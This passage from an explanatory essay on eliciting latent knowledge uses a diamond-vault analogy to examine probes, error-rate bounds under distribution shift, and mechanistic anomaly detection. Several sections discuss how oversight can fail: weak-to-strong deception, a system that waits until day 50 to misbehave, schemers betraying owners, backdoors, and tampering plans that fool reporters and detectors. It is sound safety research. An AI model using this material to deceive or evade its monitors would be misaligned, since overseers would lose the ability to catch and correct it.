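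Some features of a text are more salient than its truth. The researchers took solutions to school mathematics problems and added differences in punctuation, tense or flattery that were unrelated to whether the solutions were correct. The methods performed worse with the most salient of these features. With a collection of political statements, most methods picked out the speaker's political leaning even though the prompt clearly asked about truth. With online comments, toxicity interfered. Greenblatt had worried that what people think would be more salient than the truth, but here much more trivial features were enough to cause errors.

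Training sets may also be unbalanced, because a developer who wants to detect rare sabotage will have few or no examples of it. Canavan and colleagues trained on sequences of computer commands, of which 50%, 99% or 100% were safe and the rest malicious. The unsupervised methods did badly even with a balanced set, partly because they responded to features such as length, and often did worse with an unbalanced one. The easy-to-hard probe never uses the unbalanced set, so the imbalance can't affect it, but it relies entirely on what carries over from the simple statements.

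Finally, some questions have no answer that the model could know. The researchers mixed mathematical solutions with political value judgements. A good method should give the political judgements a middling score, but many methods were at least as confident about the politics as about the mathematics. One prompting method, which repeatedly feeds a model's own answers back to it as examples, classed all the politically liberal answers as correct. A vault owner might get a similarly confident answer when asking whether a diamond is still the same stone after someone has replaced its atoms.

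Combining several probes into an ensemble sometimes helped, as did training a single probe on both the easy labels and the unsupervised objective. For example, one kind of ensemble avoided the political feature in the statements but not the toxicity feature in the comments. No technique did reliably well across all three challenges.

This weakens the middle view as a general expectation, but it bears less directly on the claim about measured steps. Going from statements about size to lists of possibly malicious commands is a very long step, whereas Mallen and colleagues went from small additions to larger ones, and most of the probe's accuracy survived. The 2026 study also left out weak-to-strong methods and methods that fine-tune the whole model, and some of its datasets are artificial, as the researchers acknowledge. None of the experiments shows where between these two step lengths the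 carry-over stops, which an owner would want to know before taking a step.

### What an average can show about the worst case

Suppose the vault's owner wants to measure whether honesty carries over from easy cases to slightly harder ones. Viewers label the training nights from the footage, so the training set contains only cases that viewers can judge. The owner then has a trusted operator stage 200 thefts that fool the viewers, sends the jeweller to confirm that each stone is gone, and keeps these nights out of training. A simulator of the viewer would get all 200 wrong. If the reporter gets 180 right, it can't be simulating the viewer, and it couldn't have learned to imitate the jeweller because it never trained on the jeweller's labels. Mallen and colleagues call this design "sandwiching" because the system knows more than the people who train it and less than the people who grade it.

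The owner therefore learns more about the reporter by holding out the jeweller's labels than by training on them, since a reporter that simulated the jeweller would fit them too.

The 90% average still leaves the owner with 20 missed thefts. If they are scattered at random, a second look at each night might catch most of them. If they all involve the same kind of glass copy, the reporter has a blind spot, and a planner that finds that copy can use it every time. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, by Osooli, Batool and colleagues, describes how a strong model trained by a weak teacher may be confidently wrong on examples in the teacher's blind spots, which aggregate accuracy doesn't reveal. *Super(ficial)-alignment* describes a more worrying version, "weak-to-strong deception", in which a strong model behaves well in areas its teacher knows and badly where the teacher knows nothing.

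Selection makes the problem worse even without a blind spot. For the diamond set, Roger and colleagues chose a cut-off for the tampering-evidence probe without using the true answers, and 3.8% of the fake successes passed. That may be good enough if fakes turn up by accident. But if a planner kept proposing tampering plans, each with an independent 3.8% chance of passing, it would need about 26 attempts on average to get one through, and 60 attempts would give it roughly a 90% chance of at least one success. Plans made by a search are unlikely to be independent, and a search that learns from rejections could need far fewer attempts.

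Good average results still count against the most pessimistic predictions. If reporters trained on easy cases always became simulators, Mallen and colleagues' probes would have copied Bob, and on the whole they didn't. This is compatible with the theorem of Friedl and colleagues, which shows only that developers can't rule out a simulator. Good average results are also useful for low-stakes work such as guarding the umbrellas.

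The diamond's owner could take a second step by adding the staged thefts to the training set and hiring a laboratory to grade copies that would fool the jeweller. But each further step needs a better judge than the last. Canavan and colleagues warn that when no one can label the cases a method is used on, its inadequacy may "remain silent until the method fails catastrophically".

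## How much of the guarantee survives a change of inputs

The owner can bound the reporter's error rate on the labelled distribution, but its mistakes stay hidden where nobody can label the cases. Suppose the jeweller checks *n* fresh, independent nights from the labelled distribution. If the reporter errs on a fraction *p* of all nights in that distribution, it gets every checked night right with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is at most e^(−*pn*). So a reporter whose error rate exceeds ln(1/δ)/*n* has less than a δ chance of passing the test without a mistake. Langford's *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (2005) derives this as a special case of a bound that also covers tests with some errors.

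For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3, so 10,000 clean nights give an upper limit on the error rate of about 3 in 10,000. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact limit as 1 − (1 − *c*)^(1/*n*), where *c* is the confidence. The two formulas differ noticeably only for small tests. With 29 clean cases, the exact limit is 9.8% and the approximation is 10.3%. If the jeweller finds one error in the 10,000 nights, the limit rises to about 4.7 in 10,000.

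Much lower limits quickly become unaffordable. The table assumes, as before, four hours per visit and 2,000 working hours a year.

| Clean cases (95% confidence) | Limit on the error rate | Errors per million decisions at the limit | Jewellers' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 0.6 person-years |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 | 20 person-years |
| 29,956 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 60 person-years |
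| 299,572 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 600 person-years |
| about 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 | 6,000 person-years |

An owner who has seen no errors in 10,000 nights can't rule out 300 errors in the next million decisions. The true number may be far smaller, but the test can't show that. A reporter that errs ten times in a million cases would pass the test 90% of the time, almost as often as one that errs once in a million, so a pass hardly helps the owner tell them apart. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that this is true of safety tests in general. The rarer a failure is, the less anyone can learn from not seeing it in a test of fixed size. Kaur doesn't conclude that such tests are worthless. A few hundred trials without a failure are good evidence against failures that happen once in a hundred cases.

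The limit also depends on the choice of formula. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems for regulators, uses Hoeffding's inequality and acknowledges that it is notoriously conservative. For 10,000 clean nights, it gives a limit of about 1.2%, forty times higher than Langford's. A regulator who required an error rate below 1% would therefore reject the reporter under Hoeffding's inequality and approve it under Langford's formula, on the same evidence. Under either formula, a small chance remains that the true error rate is above the certified limit. If twenty owners each tested a reporter whose error rate was just over Langford's limit, about one would see a clean test.

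### Where the test itself can go wrong

Langford describes independent draws from the distribution as the only assumption in his model that nobody can verify. It can fail even if nobody cheats. Suppose the owner builds the 10,000 test nights from 400 basic plans, each with 25 small variations. If the reporter is wrong about one variation, it's more likely to be wrong about the others, so the test gives less information than 10,000 unrelated nights would. Kaur uses a standard correction, dividing the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the size of each family and ρ is the correlation within it. With a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, the test is equivalent to about 2,900 independent cases, and the limit rises to 1 in 1,000. If the reporter were always right about every variation of a plan or wrong about all of them, only 400 cases would count and the limit would be 0.75%.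 Kaur notes that the correction is approximate, but clustering always weakens a clean test.

The owner also has to settle on a reporter before anyone sees the test cases. Suppose that whenever the jeweller finds an error, the owner retrains the reporter and tests it on another 10,000 nights, for up to ten tests in all. If each version's error rate is just above the limit, each has a 5% chance of passing its test with no errors, so the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The owner can correct for this by dividing δ among the ten tests, which raises the limit for each from 3.0 to 5.3 in 10,000.

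Testing a reporter on its own training cases gives a much looser limit on its error rate. Langford gives a bound for this kind of test that rises with the reporter's complexity. If the reporter makes no errors on *n* training cases and can be described in *b* bits, in a language chosen before training, the limit is (*b* ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/*n*. With 10,000 cases, the limit is about 7% for a reporter that fits in 1,000 bits. A linear probe with 4,096 weights stored at 8 bits each takes 32,768 bits, and the formula gives 227%, which doesn't limit the error rate at all. Tighter bounds of this kind exist, but holding out fresh cases is much simpler if the owner can get them.

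Many owners would like to check results as they come in and stop testing once the limit is low enough, but a bound for a fixed number of cases doesn't allow this. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) built a bound that stays valid whenever the developer chooses to stop. It limits the chance that the next output contains a kind of failure that testing hasn't yet found. They tried it on about 5,000 real sessions of AI coding agents, in which an AI judge had identified 538 kinds of failure. Certifying that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10% took about 3,000 sessions on average. The guarantee is weak for so many sessions because new kinds of failure kept appearing.

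Li and colleagues also let an unreliable AI judge label most of the sessions, and checked a random sample to correct for its mistakes. One version needed 896 true labels instead of about 3,000, but it had to go through almost 9,000 sessions. The vault's owner could have viewers label most nights and send the jeweller to a random few. If a theft fooled the jeweller, a wrong answer about it would still count as correct, since all of these limits depend on the final labels being right.

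### Errors too rare to sample

Other researchers try to estimate the probability of rare failures without waiting for them to occur. At ARC, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared two ways of doing this on small language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. One searches for inputs that produce the rare output and corrects for the bias this introduces, and the other fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activations and extrapolates. Both beat random sampling, and the search method did better than extrapolation.

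*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates probabilities between 10^−5 and 10^−9 by breaking the rare event into a chain of less rare ones. If one in ten outputs reaches a certain score, one in ten of those reaches a higher score, and so on for six levels, the top score has a probability of one in a million, but no step requires estimating a probability below one in ten. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead extrapolate from the queries most likely to produce a bad behaviour in testing. They report that their forecasts remain accurate for up to a thousand times as many queries as they tested.

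These methods would help an owner less than they seem to. Wu and Hilton estimate the probability of a property of the model's output, which a computer can check without any information about the world outside the model. But whether the reporter's "yes" is wrong depends on where the diamond is. An owner could use the methods to estimate how often the reporter will answer yes, but estimating how often that answer will be false requires a way to recognise a false yes, which the owner lacks on the hardest nights.

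### Multiplying the limit when the inputs shift

All the limits so far apply to the labelled distribution *D*. Let *P* be the distribution of inputs the reporter receives in use, and let *w*(*x*) = *P*(*x*)/*D*(*x*) be how much more likely input *x* is in use than among the labelled cases. The error rate in use is the average over *D* of *w*(*x*) times the reporter's error on *x*. So if *w*(*x*) never exceeds *W*, the error rate in use is at most *W* times the error rate on *D*. *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, by Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, studies what can be learned when the ratio is bounded in this way and when it isn't.

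If *W* is 100, the limit of 3 in 10,000 becomes 3%. A reporter can reach this limit. Suppose it is wrong on every foggy night, and 3 in 10,000 labelled nights are foggy. There's about a 5% chance that the test contains no foggy night. If the vault then moves to a coast where 3% of nights are foggy, the same reporter will be wrong 3% of the time. Once *W* passes about 3,300, the limit exceeds 100% and is useless.

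The weather reports of Friedl and colleagues show how quickly *W* can grow. Temperatures are 10 ± 5°C in training and 20 ± 4°C in the hotter country (mean ± standard deviation). If both follow bell curves and nothing else about the reports changes, the ratio is only about 9 at 20°C, a typical reading in the hotter country. But it peaks at about 320, near 38°C, which raises the limit on the error rate to 9.7%. If the hotter country's standard deviation were also 5°C, the ratio would keep growing with the temperature, and there would be no finite *W*. Cortes and colleagues use two bell curves of equal width to show how easily this happens.

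Cortes and colleagues show that a weaker guarantee is still possible if the average of *w*² over the labelled distribution is finite. For the two curves of equal width, that average is e^4, or about 55. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error rate in use is then at most the square root of 55 × 0.0003, or about 13%, compared with 3 in 10,000 on the labelled distribution.

Small changes also multiply across features. If a description of a night has 20 independent features, and each has a value that is 1.3 times as likely in use as in training, *W* is 1.3^20, or about 190. A night in the vault has many more than 20 features. The owner would need to know the ratio, or at least an upper bound on it, but usually has only a sample from each distribution. Li and colleagues' guarantee under a change of inputs requires a ratio that is known and bounded.

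They also point out that mixing the distributions can enforce the bound. If a tenth of the labelled cases are drawn at random from the inputs in use, no input can be more than ten times as likely in use as in the labelled set, so *W* is at most 10. The owner doesn't need to understand how the inputs have changed, but does need correct labels for every case in that tenth, so this method can't extend the guarantee to cases that nobody can label.

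The ratio argument also requires the same input to have the same true answer in use as in training. A jammed wind gauge breaks this condition, because a report of "no wind" that was nearly always right in training may now come from a windy place. In the vault, a burglar breaks it by learning to copy the pattern of footage from ordinary nights. The footage and planned actions can then be identical to those of a labelled night, with *W* equal to 1, even though the diamond is gone. The predictor's internal state may reflect some of the difference, but the limit on the error rate doesn't carry over.

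### Inputs that could never have been in the labelled set

If an input that occurs in use has zero probability under *D*, its ratio is infinite and there is no longer a limit. Kaur argues more generally that a system can pass the test and still fail nearly every time in use, if all its failures are on inputs that almost never appear in the test but make up almost all inputs in use. To rule this out, an owner has to assume something about how the two distributions are connected, and that assumption can't come from the test.

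A reporter can fail on the nights in use even when their distribution closely resembles that of the labelled nights. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) give an example that can be adapted to the vault. Suppose a timer on the door has thousands of settings. The labelled nights use only odd-numbered settings, and the diamond is safe on all of them. The nights in use have only even-numbered settings, and each of those lets a thief in. Any range of settings contains almost the same share of nights from both distributions, so they are nearly identical by a measure that compares ranges. The same rule, that odd settings are safe and even ones are not, also holds for both. Yet a reporter that always says the diamond is safe is right on every labelled night and wrong on every night in use. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* proves that, given only these two kinds of similarity, no learning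 algorithm is guaranteed to succeed without labelled cases from the distribution in use.

But an infinite *W* doesn't mean that the reporter will fail. *Broadening the training set for alignment* argues that dividing inputs into familiar and unfamiliar is too coarse, and gives the example of a network learning to recognise forks. A network that has seen forks with three and five tines is more likely to recognise a four-tined fork than a two-tined wooden one seen from below through a glass table. *W* is infinite for both if neither was possible in training. An owner can learn something about the difference between the two cases from the experiments with easy and hard questions, but not from the ratio.

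The guarantee also depends on how often new inputs occur. Suppose 99% of nights in use are like the labelled ones and 1% are of a kind that was never labelled. At worst, the reporter is wrong on all the new nights and on 3 in 10,000 of the others, so its overall error rate is at most about 1.03%. Mohri's *Adaptation Theory and Algorithms* gives a general version. If the loss on each input is between 0 and 1, the average losses under two distributions differ by at most the sum, over all inputs, of the absolute differences in probability. Here that sum is 2%, so the limit is slightly looser, at 2.03%. This may be fine for umbrellas, but it isn't very reassuring for a diamond, since a thief chooses which nights are the new ones.

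### A planner that chooses among the answers

The planner also chooses which inputs the reporter answers questions about. Suppose it samples 1,000 plans, and each has a 3 in 10,000 chance of being a bad plan that the reporter wrongly reports as safe. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such plan is 1 − 0.9997^1,000, or about 26%.

The chance that the reporter is wrong about at least one of the 1,000 plans on a given night depends on how its errors are related. If it were wrong about all 1,000 plans on 3 nights in 10,000 and about none on other nights, the chance would be 0.03%. However the errors are related, the chance is at most the sum of the error rates for each plan, which is 1,000 × 0.0003 = 30%. *R-BED* recommends using this sum when nobody knows how much the failures overlap.

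The planner chooses the approved plan with the best-looking forecast, which can favour bad plans. Real defences may leave traces on camera, such as a thief near the pedestal or a light that flickers when a door locks, while a plan that shows the camera a still picture of the diamond has a forecast with none of these traces. If the planner always prefers such a plan when there is one, it will run a bad plan on 26% of nights. That is roughly 860 times as often as if it chose at random among the plans that the reporter approved, when it would run a bad one about 3 times in 10,000.

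Choosing the best of *N* sampled plans changes the inputs, and the ratio *W* measures the change. A plan can be chosen only if it is among the samples, and the chance of that is at most *N* times its chance of being drawn once, so *W* is at most *N*. For 1,000 plans, this limits the error rate to 30%, the same as the sum. For 100,000 plans a night, the limit is above 100%. Every plan the planner considered came from the labelled distribution, but the plans it carries out do not follow that distribution.

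To keep the chance of running a bad plan below 1 in 1,000 a night with 1,000 plans to choose from, the owner would need a limit of one in a million per plan, which takes about 3 million clean cases. Even then, the chance that at least one bad plan gets through in a year could be as high as about 31%.

*N* limits the damage only if the planner draws plans and picks one. A planner that improves a plan step by step, keeping each change that raises the score, can move much further from the training distribution. Suppose a plan sets the timing of 40 locks, with ten options for each, and the labelled nights sample the 10^40 possible plans evenly. A planner that always finds the highest-scoring plan makes it 10^40 times as likely as it was in training. If that is a bad plan that the reporter approves, the planner will use it every night, even though random sampling would never have found it. This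 can happen without the planner trying to deceive the reporter, because it discards the bad plans that the reporter catches, keeps those that the reporter misses, and ranks the remaining plans by how good they look.

### Testing the plans that survive selection

One way around this is to test the reporter on the plans that the planner chooses after the reporter has filtered them. The test cases then come from the distribution in use, so *W* is 1 and the number of plans the planner considered no longer affects the calculation. But the vault runs only one chosen plan a night, so 3,000 clean checks, enough to bring the limit down to 0.1%, take a little over eight years. The results also apply only to the planner and reporter that produced them. If the owner gives the planner more computing power or retrains the reporter, different plans get through and the testing has to start again. Continued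 training has the same problem, because each update changes the distribution that the last test measured.

Mixing also works here. If a tenth of the labelled cases are plans that the planner chose, *W* is at most 10, but this bound holds only until the planner or the reporter changes.

The owner could also hire people to search for plans that fool the reporter, which can be far more efficient than random testing. Kaur's calculation depends on how often a campaign succeeds against a bad system and how often it seems to succeed against an acceptable one. If these rates are 90% and 10%, one campaign that finds nothing cuts the odds that the system is bad by a factor of nine. Random testing would need about 4,400 cases without a failure to provide the same evidence when distinguishing a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from one half as high. A hundred attempts by one team count as one trial if each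 builds on the last. To estimate the 90%, the owner has to measure how often the team catches a reporter known to be bad, such as one deliberately trained to imitate the viewers. The team may still do worse against a reporter with a different fault.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) studies a related quantity, the probability that an AI agent finishes a multi-step task in a limited number of tries. It applies its method to a published evaluation and presents the result as a conditional calculation, not as a claim about the systems in that evaluation. An owner should read the 26% in the same way. It assumes that the reporter has a particular error rate, which it may not have, that the plans are independent, which they may not be, and that the planner always prefers the fake. If the planner is strong, the owner has least reason to think the last assumption too pessimistic.

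## Whether unfamiliar situations can be recognised in time

The limits on the reporter's error rate hold only on nights that resemble the labelled ones. On other nights, the owner depends on the novelty check in the flag-and-review procedure, which must raise a flag before the vault carries out a bad plan.

The simplest check compares new inputs with those seen in training. In an interview with Filan (2023), the ARC researcher Mark Xu gave the analogy of a manufacturer who can't say what a bad widget looks like but knows that the average widget is fine. The manufacturer measures every widget and holds back any that is more than a few standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements.

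In the vault, a check like this raises false alarms and misses real thefts. Fog sets it off when nothing is wrong, and a thief can evade it by putting a good photograph in front of the lens so that the footage looks ordinary. Comparing plans as well as footage doesn't help much. Nearly all the plans a strong planner ranks highest are unlike the labelled ones, whether they protect the diamond or lose it, so the check would flag almost everything.

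Mechanistic anomaly detection instead compares how the model processes an input with how it processed the trusted ones. ARC notes that the two comparisons can give different results, because a model may process a very odd input in its usual way, or an innocuous one in an unusual way.

### Explaining the normal behaviour

The method starts from trusted nights, when the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault. For the predictor to forecast a safe-looking diamond, millions of pixels have to form the right pattern, several cameras have to show matching views, and the diamond has to keep its shape and place from frame to frame. Something in the predictor's weights consistently produces this pattern, and the first step is to find an explanation of how, which ARC calls π. The explanation has to cover how the weights work, not just that they came from training on real footage.

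The next step is to take a new night on which the predictor also forecasts a safe-looking diamond, and test whether π accounts for this forecast too. Suppose the predictor simulates physics, and π is that the cameras pick up light from an arrangement of atoms that stays put. If a thief swaps the diamond for a copy between two frames, the footage looks the same, but the atoms did not stay put, so π doesn't account for the forecast. ARC argues that this is true even if the copy matches the original atom for atom. A diamond's atoms normally stay put because small disturbances can't dislodge them, whereas the theft was a large disturbance that somebody engineered to leave no trace.

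In the general version, a function *f* combines the model with some property of its output, such as how safe the diamond looks, and E[*f*] is the average of *f* over the trusted cases. For a new input *x*\*, the detector has to estimate how much of *f*(*x*\*) − E[*f*] comes from the reasons *f* varies on the trusted cases and how much comes from new reasons.

Xu applied the idea to a system that is waiting to misbehave. Every day it checks whether day 50 has arrived, and it behaves well if not. Its developers train it up to day 40 and use it until day 60. It behaves perfectly throughout training, but a full explanation of that behaviour has to include the fact that the check always gave the same result. On day 50 the result changes, and a detector can flag this without anyone knowing what the system is about to do. But plenty of harmless things are also constant in training. If every training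 case is dated before 2023, an input from 2024 breaks the explanation in the same way.

### The allowance for bad reasons

A large model probably has many separate mechanisms that lead to the same forecast, and nobody may know which of them are harmless. Christiano's rule is designed to work without that knowledge:

1. Explain the behaviour on the trusted cases, and split the explanation into mechanisms. In the simplest case there are *N* of them, no two operate at once, and mechanism *k* produces the behaviour with probability *p*ₖ.
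2. Choose an allowance ε that is larger than the total probability of all the bad mechanisms.
3. Call a set of mechanisms "plausibly good" if it accounts for at least a share 1 − ε of the behaviour, so that its probabilities add up to at least (1 − ε)(*p*₁ + … + *p*_N).
4. When the behaviour occurs on a new input, work out how much of it each plausibly good set explains, and take the lowest figure.
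5. If some plausibly good set fails to explain the behaviour, treat the input as abnormal.

Suppose that the trusted nights show a safe-looking diamond for four reasons, and that ε is 0.1%.

| Mechanism | Share of trusted nights | Can a plausibly good set leave it out? | Result on a new night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | 95% | No | Passes |
| A cleaner lifts it and puts it back | 4.94% | No | Passes |
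| A small earth tremor shifts it and it settles again | 0.05% | Yes | Flagged |
| Somebody tampers with the camera | 0.01% | Yes | Flagged |

The owner needs only the shares in the table, not the descriptions. The rule flags both the tampering and the tremor because each is rare enough to be one of the bad reasons. The tremor is a false alarm, which the owner can't avoid without knowing which rare reasons are bad.

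The rule fails if the trusted cases contain more tampering than the owner allows for. If tampering made up 0.2% of them, no plausibly good set could leave it out, and the rule would pass tampering from then on. If the jeweller checks 10,000 random trusted nights and finds no tampering, its rate is below 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, so an allowance of 0.1% is large enough unless some thefts fooled the jeweller.

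Real explanations won't split into a tidy list, so ARC generalises the rule to sub-explanations, which keep some of the mechanisms in π and ignore the rest. It then takes the worst case over every sub-explanation that still accounts for 1 − ε of the trusted behaviour. The result depends on what counts as a sub-explanation. Choosing one has to be like choosing terms from a sum, because if people could choose individual cases, they could always find a sub-explanation that gave the verdict they wanted.

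The rule can raise false alarms even when inputs haven't changed. In ARC's example, ε is one in a billion and there are a billion equally common types of object permanence (the principle that things stay where they are). Each type then accounts for only a fraction ε of cases, so the rule can't distinguish it from tampering. ARC calls such failures mild and suggests either a smaller ε or a planner whose plans rely on the various reasons in their usual proportions. But in this example the rule would flag every night, because each one depends on some type that a plausibly good set can leave out.

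Xu made a related estimate for a system whose inputs keep coming from the same distribution. If a million trusted cases contain nothing bad, a detector can flag every mechanism absent from those cases, and he expects false alarms on roughly one case in a million. That rate is right for any one mechanism but not necessarily for all mechanisms combined. If there were a million harmless mechanisms, each with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring, about 37% would be missing from the trusted set, and the detector would flag about 37% of new cases. Li and colleagues' coding agents kept failing in new ways after thousands of sessions, which suggests that long tails of rare mechanisms do occur.

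### A clever defence looks like tampering

ARC regards false alarms as much more serious when inputs change. In its example, a clever defence stops a thief after trusted nights with no attempted thefts. Because the defence contributed nothing to the trusted behaviour, a plausibly good set can leave it out without penalty, so the rule flags it just as it flags tampering.

A commenter on ARC's post, Vaniver, thought this was the typical case. People want a safe cure for a cancer that nobody can yet treat, and no trusted case contains a patient who recovered for the normal reason. Christiano replied that the patient needs to appear healthy on camera for the normal reason, but can be healthy for a new one. This works only if the detector can tell where the ordinary part of the explanation begins.

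He proposes to solve this by comparing the camera's reading with the pressure plate's. The two readings share a single cause if the diamond is safe, but not if a thief has faked them both.

The amended rule applies to explanations of the agreement between the sensors. As before, a sub-explanation has to account for 1 − ε of the agreement on trusted nights. It must now also explain each sensor's reading separately on the new night. Among the sub-explanations that do both, the rule selects the one that explains the least of the agreement on that night.

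- **After a clever defence**, a sub-explanation has to include the link from the defence to the diamond's safety, or it couldn't explain either reading. It already has to include the link from the diamond's safety to the agreement, because that link produces the agreement on trusted nights. Together the two links explain the agreement on the new night, and the rule lets it pass.
- **After tampering**, a sub-explanation can include the thief's effect on the camera and his effect on the plate, and leave out the fact that the two go together. It still explains the trusted nights, where nobody tampered. It doesn't explain why the readings agree on this one, so the rule flags it.

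In May 2025 David Matolcsi, who had worked on ARC's theory team from October 2023 to January 2025, published a critical series of posts called *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. He expected false alarms to be more common than his former colleagues did. He imagined a thief and the vault's system fighting over the diamond with swarms of tiny robots, after which the diamond drops back into place. He found it hard to believe that any rule would count this as the usual explanation and still flag tampering. He suspected that even a new type of drill might set off an alarm. He also admitted that the disagreement was hard to pin down because nobody had a working algorithm.

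He described the remedy slightly differently. If you delete half the actions from a tampering plan, one camera may show the diamond while the other doesn't, whereas with an honest plan the cameras will still agree, even if they show an empty pedestal. Matolcsi liked the idea but saw several gaps in it. A plan with 40 actions has about a trillion subsets, although he thought an efficient search could deal with that. A system could also hire people to do the tampering, and half of a hiring plan produces either no tampering or all of it. He knew of no proposed solution for cases where an honest system faces an opponent who tampers. If a thief attacks both cameras and the system protects both, deleting half of the system's actions can leave one camera doctored and the other sound, so the test wrongly flags the honest plan as tampering.

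### When the normal explanation holds and the diamond is gone

A detector can also fail to raise an alarm when it should. Ramana Kumar, another commenter on ARC's post, pointed out that a safe-looking diamond on the trusted nights has two explanations. The first is that the vault held a diamond, the cameras worked, and the predictor forecast correctly. The second, π, describes circuits in the predictor, and a detector can test only π. The predictor's apparent object permanence may be a group of circuits that happen to act like it on trusted nights, or its idea of a diamond may be one that no person would accept. On some new night, π might then fully explain the forecast even though the diamond was gone.

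Christiano's answer is that his rule considers the worst case among explanations, so an explanation that covers both the trusted nights and the theft does no harm as long as another covers the trusted nights but not the theft. He asked for a concrete story of how every explanation could cover both, beginning with what the thief does to make the diamond look undisturbed. He couldn't construct one and tentatively believed it was impossible.

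Christiano found a reason for optimism in mathematics. Some calculations can give the same result through two clearly different mechanisms, and in every such case he knew of, an efficient randomised test could tell them apart. For example, if *n* is prime, *x*ⁿ and *x* always leave the same remainder when divided by *n*. Some composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, also have this property. The smallest is 561 (3 × 11 × 17). Checking for the property therefore doesn't distinguish them from primes, but a slightly modified test does. Christiano didn't know whether this pattern was an accident of number theory or a general law, and he asked for counterexamples.

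This exchange leaves out a simpler way for the diamond to disappear. If the predictor also fails to detect the theft, its computation that night is the normal one, so nothing inside it could set off an alarm.

Kumar later objected that the approach was unfalsifiable. A counterexample would need a predictor that knows the diamond is gone while the usual explanation still applies, and if knowing just means that the explanation has changed, no such case can exist. Christiano disagreed, because several steps could visibly fail. ARC might not find a workable definition of "explanation", a way to compute explanations, or a way to keep the number of sub-explanations small enough to avoid false alarms. Researchers could also test a finished method on planted backdoors, in which an attacker trains a model to misbehave when it receives a secret trigger. The defender has to commit to a detection method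 before the attacker chooses the trigger.

The hardest case may be a system that was scheming all along. Filan suggested to Xu that a description of the system's reasoning can be general enough to cover its betrayal. At a high enough level, someone learning chess for the first time is reasoning in familiar ways, and a system that waits for its chance to betray its owners is still doing the same thing when it takes that chance. Xu called the objection extremely valid. Matolcsi also raised it, arguing that a schemer that turns on its owners is, as always, taking whatever action helps it gain power. Christiano replied to a similar comment by Vikrant Varma that a schemer's decision in training always comes out as "tell the truth". An explanation that replaces the decision with that constant therefore accounts for all the trusted behaviour but can't account for the first lie. This reply works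 if the decision is a separate step in the computation, as in the example of day 50. It is less convincing if the trusted behaviour already included small deceptions, as Matolcsi feared.

### What detectors have achieved so far

The experiments use much cruder methods than Christiano's rule. These methods learn what numbers inside the model look like on trusted cases, then score new cases by how far their numbers depart from that pattern. The experiments test them on quirky models, which answer correctly for "Alice" and follow a faulty rule for "Bob".

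Mallen and colleagues tried this in 2023 as part of the original quirky-model work. They trained probes at each layer to predict the model's answers to Alice's easy questions, and then looked for hard questions on which the probes' predictions formed an unusual pattern. According to EleutherAI, the research group behind the study, the detector had an average AUROC of 0.95 across the datasets, and close to 0.99 where the model had firmly learned Bob's errors. (AUROC here is the chance that the detector rates a random Bob case as stranger than a random Alice case.)

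A detector could have achieved this result just by noticing the name, because every trusted prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob". EleutherAI made the task harder by using 16 names that behave like Alice and 16 that behave like Bob. The trusted cases used four of the Alice-like names, and the test used twelve other names of each kind. The 2023 method did significantly worse with the new names.

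EleutherAI then tried many other detectors on the same model, Mistral 7B, in two settings:

- An *online* detector learns only from trusted cases and has to judge each new case as it comes.
- An *offline* detector also receives the whole batch of new cases, without knowing which are anomalous, and can look for a cluster that stands apart.

The best online detector used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a case lies from the average of the trusted cases, relative to how much those cases vary in that direction. Its average AUROC was 0.87, while the best offline detector reached 0.94. Another method suggests "no" as the answer, repeats the question and measures how much the model's answer shifts. It scored 0.51, about the same as random guessing.

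The activation-based detectors' average scores combine almost perfect results on most datasets with weak results on three. One of the three was a set of science questions in which more than 95% of the easy questions had the answer "true" and more than 95% of the hard ones "false", so harmless cases looked very strange too. This is a fair imitation of what happens when inputs change for innocent reasons.

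EleutherAI had kept another model, Llama 3.1 8B, out of the experiments until it had finished developing its detectors, and it didn't do well on it. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, report the averages over all detectors:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 0.90 |
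| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Sentiment of a review | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Llama hadn't properly learned Bob's errors on the hemisphere, sentence and science tasks, so there was little for a detector to find. It had learned them on the population and sentiment tasks, but the detectors still missed them. The best online detector averaged 0.76 on Llama, and the best offline one averaged 0.79. Figures for Mistral, the better model, also vary between reports. Johnston and colleagues give 0.82 for the Mahalanobis detector, not 0.87.

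Combining detectors helps when one catches what another misses. Johnston and colleagues found that detectors based on the model's activations tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between their scores. Detectors that estimate each component's effect on the final answer were less closely related to these (0.60), but simply combining the two kinds brought no improvement. Performance depended most on how far apart the model's internal states for Alice and Bob were, and no detector did well when they nearly overlapped.

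In its second update, EleutherAI called the results discouraging, because Llama was clearly misbehaving and the methods couldn't reliably detect it. EleutherAI also tried two more elaborate ways of describing the model's internal states, which did about as well as the plain distance, and then put this line of work aside. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such methods may be useful in low-stakes settings, but that high-stakes settings probably need better detectors and tests. The umbrellas are the low-stakes case, because their owner can collect a batch of strange nights and study it afterwards, while the owner of the diamond needs the online detector to work the first time.

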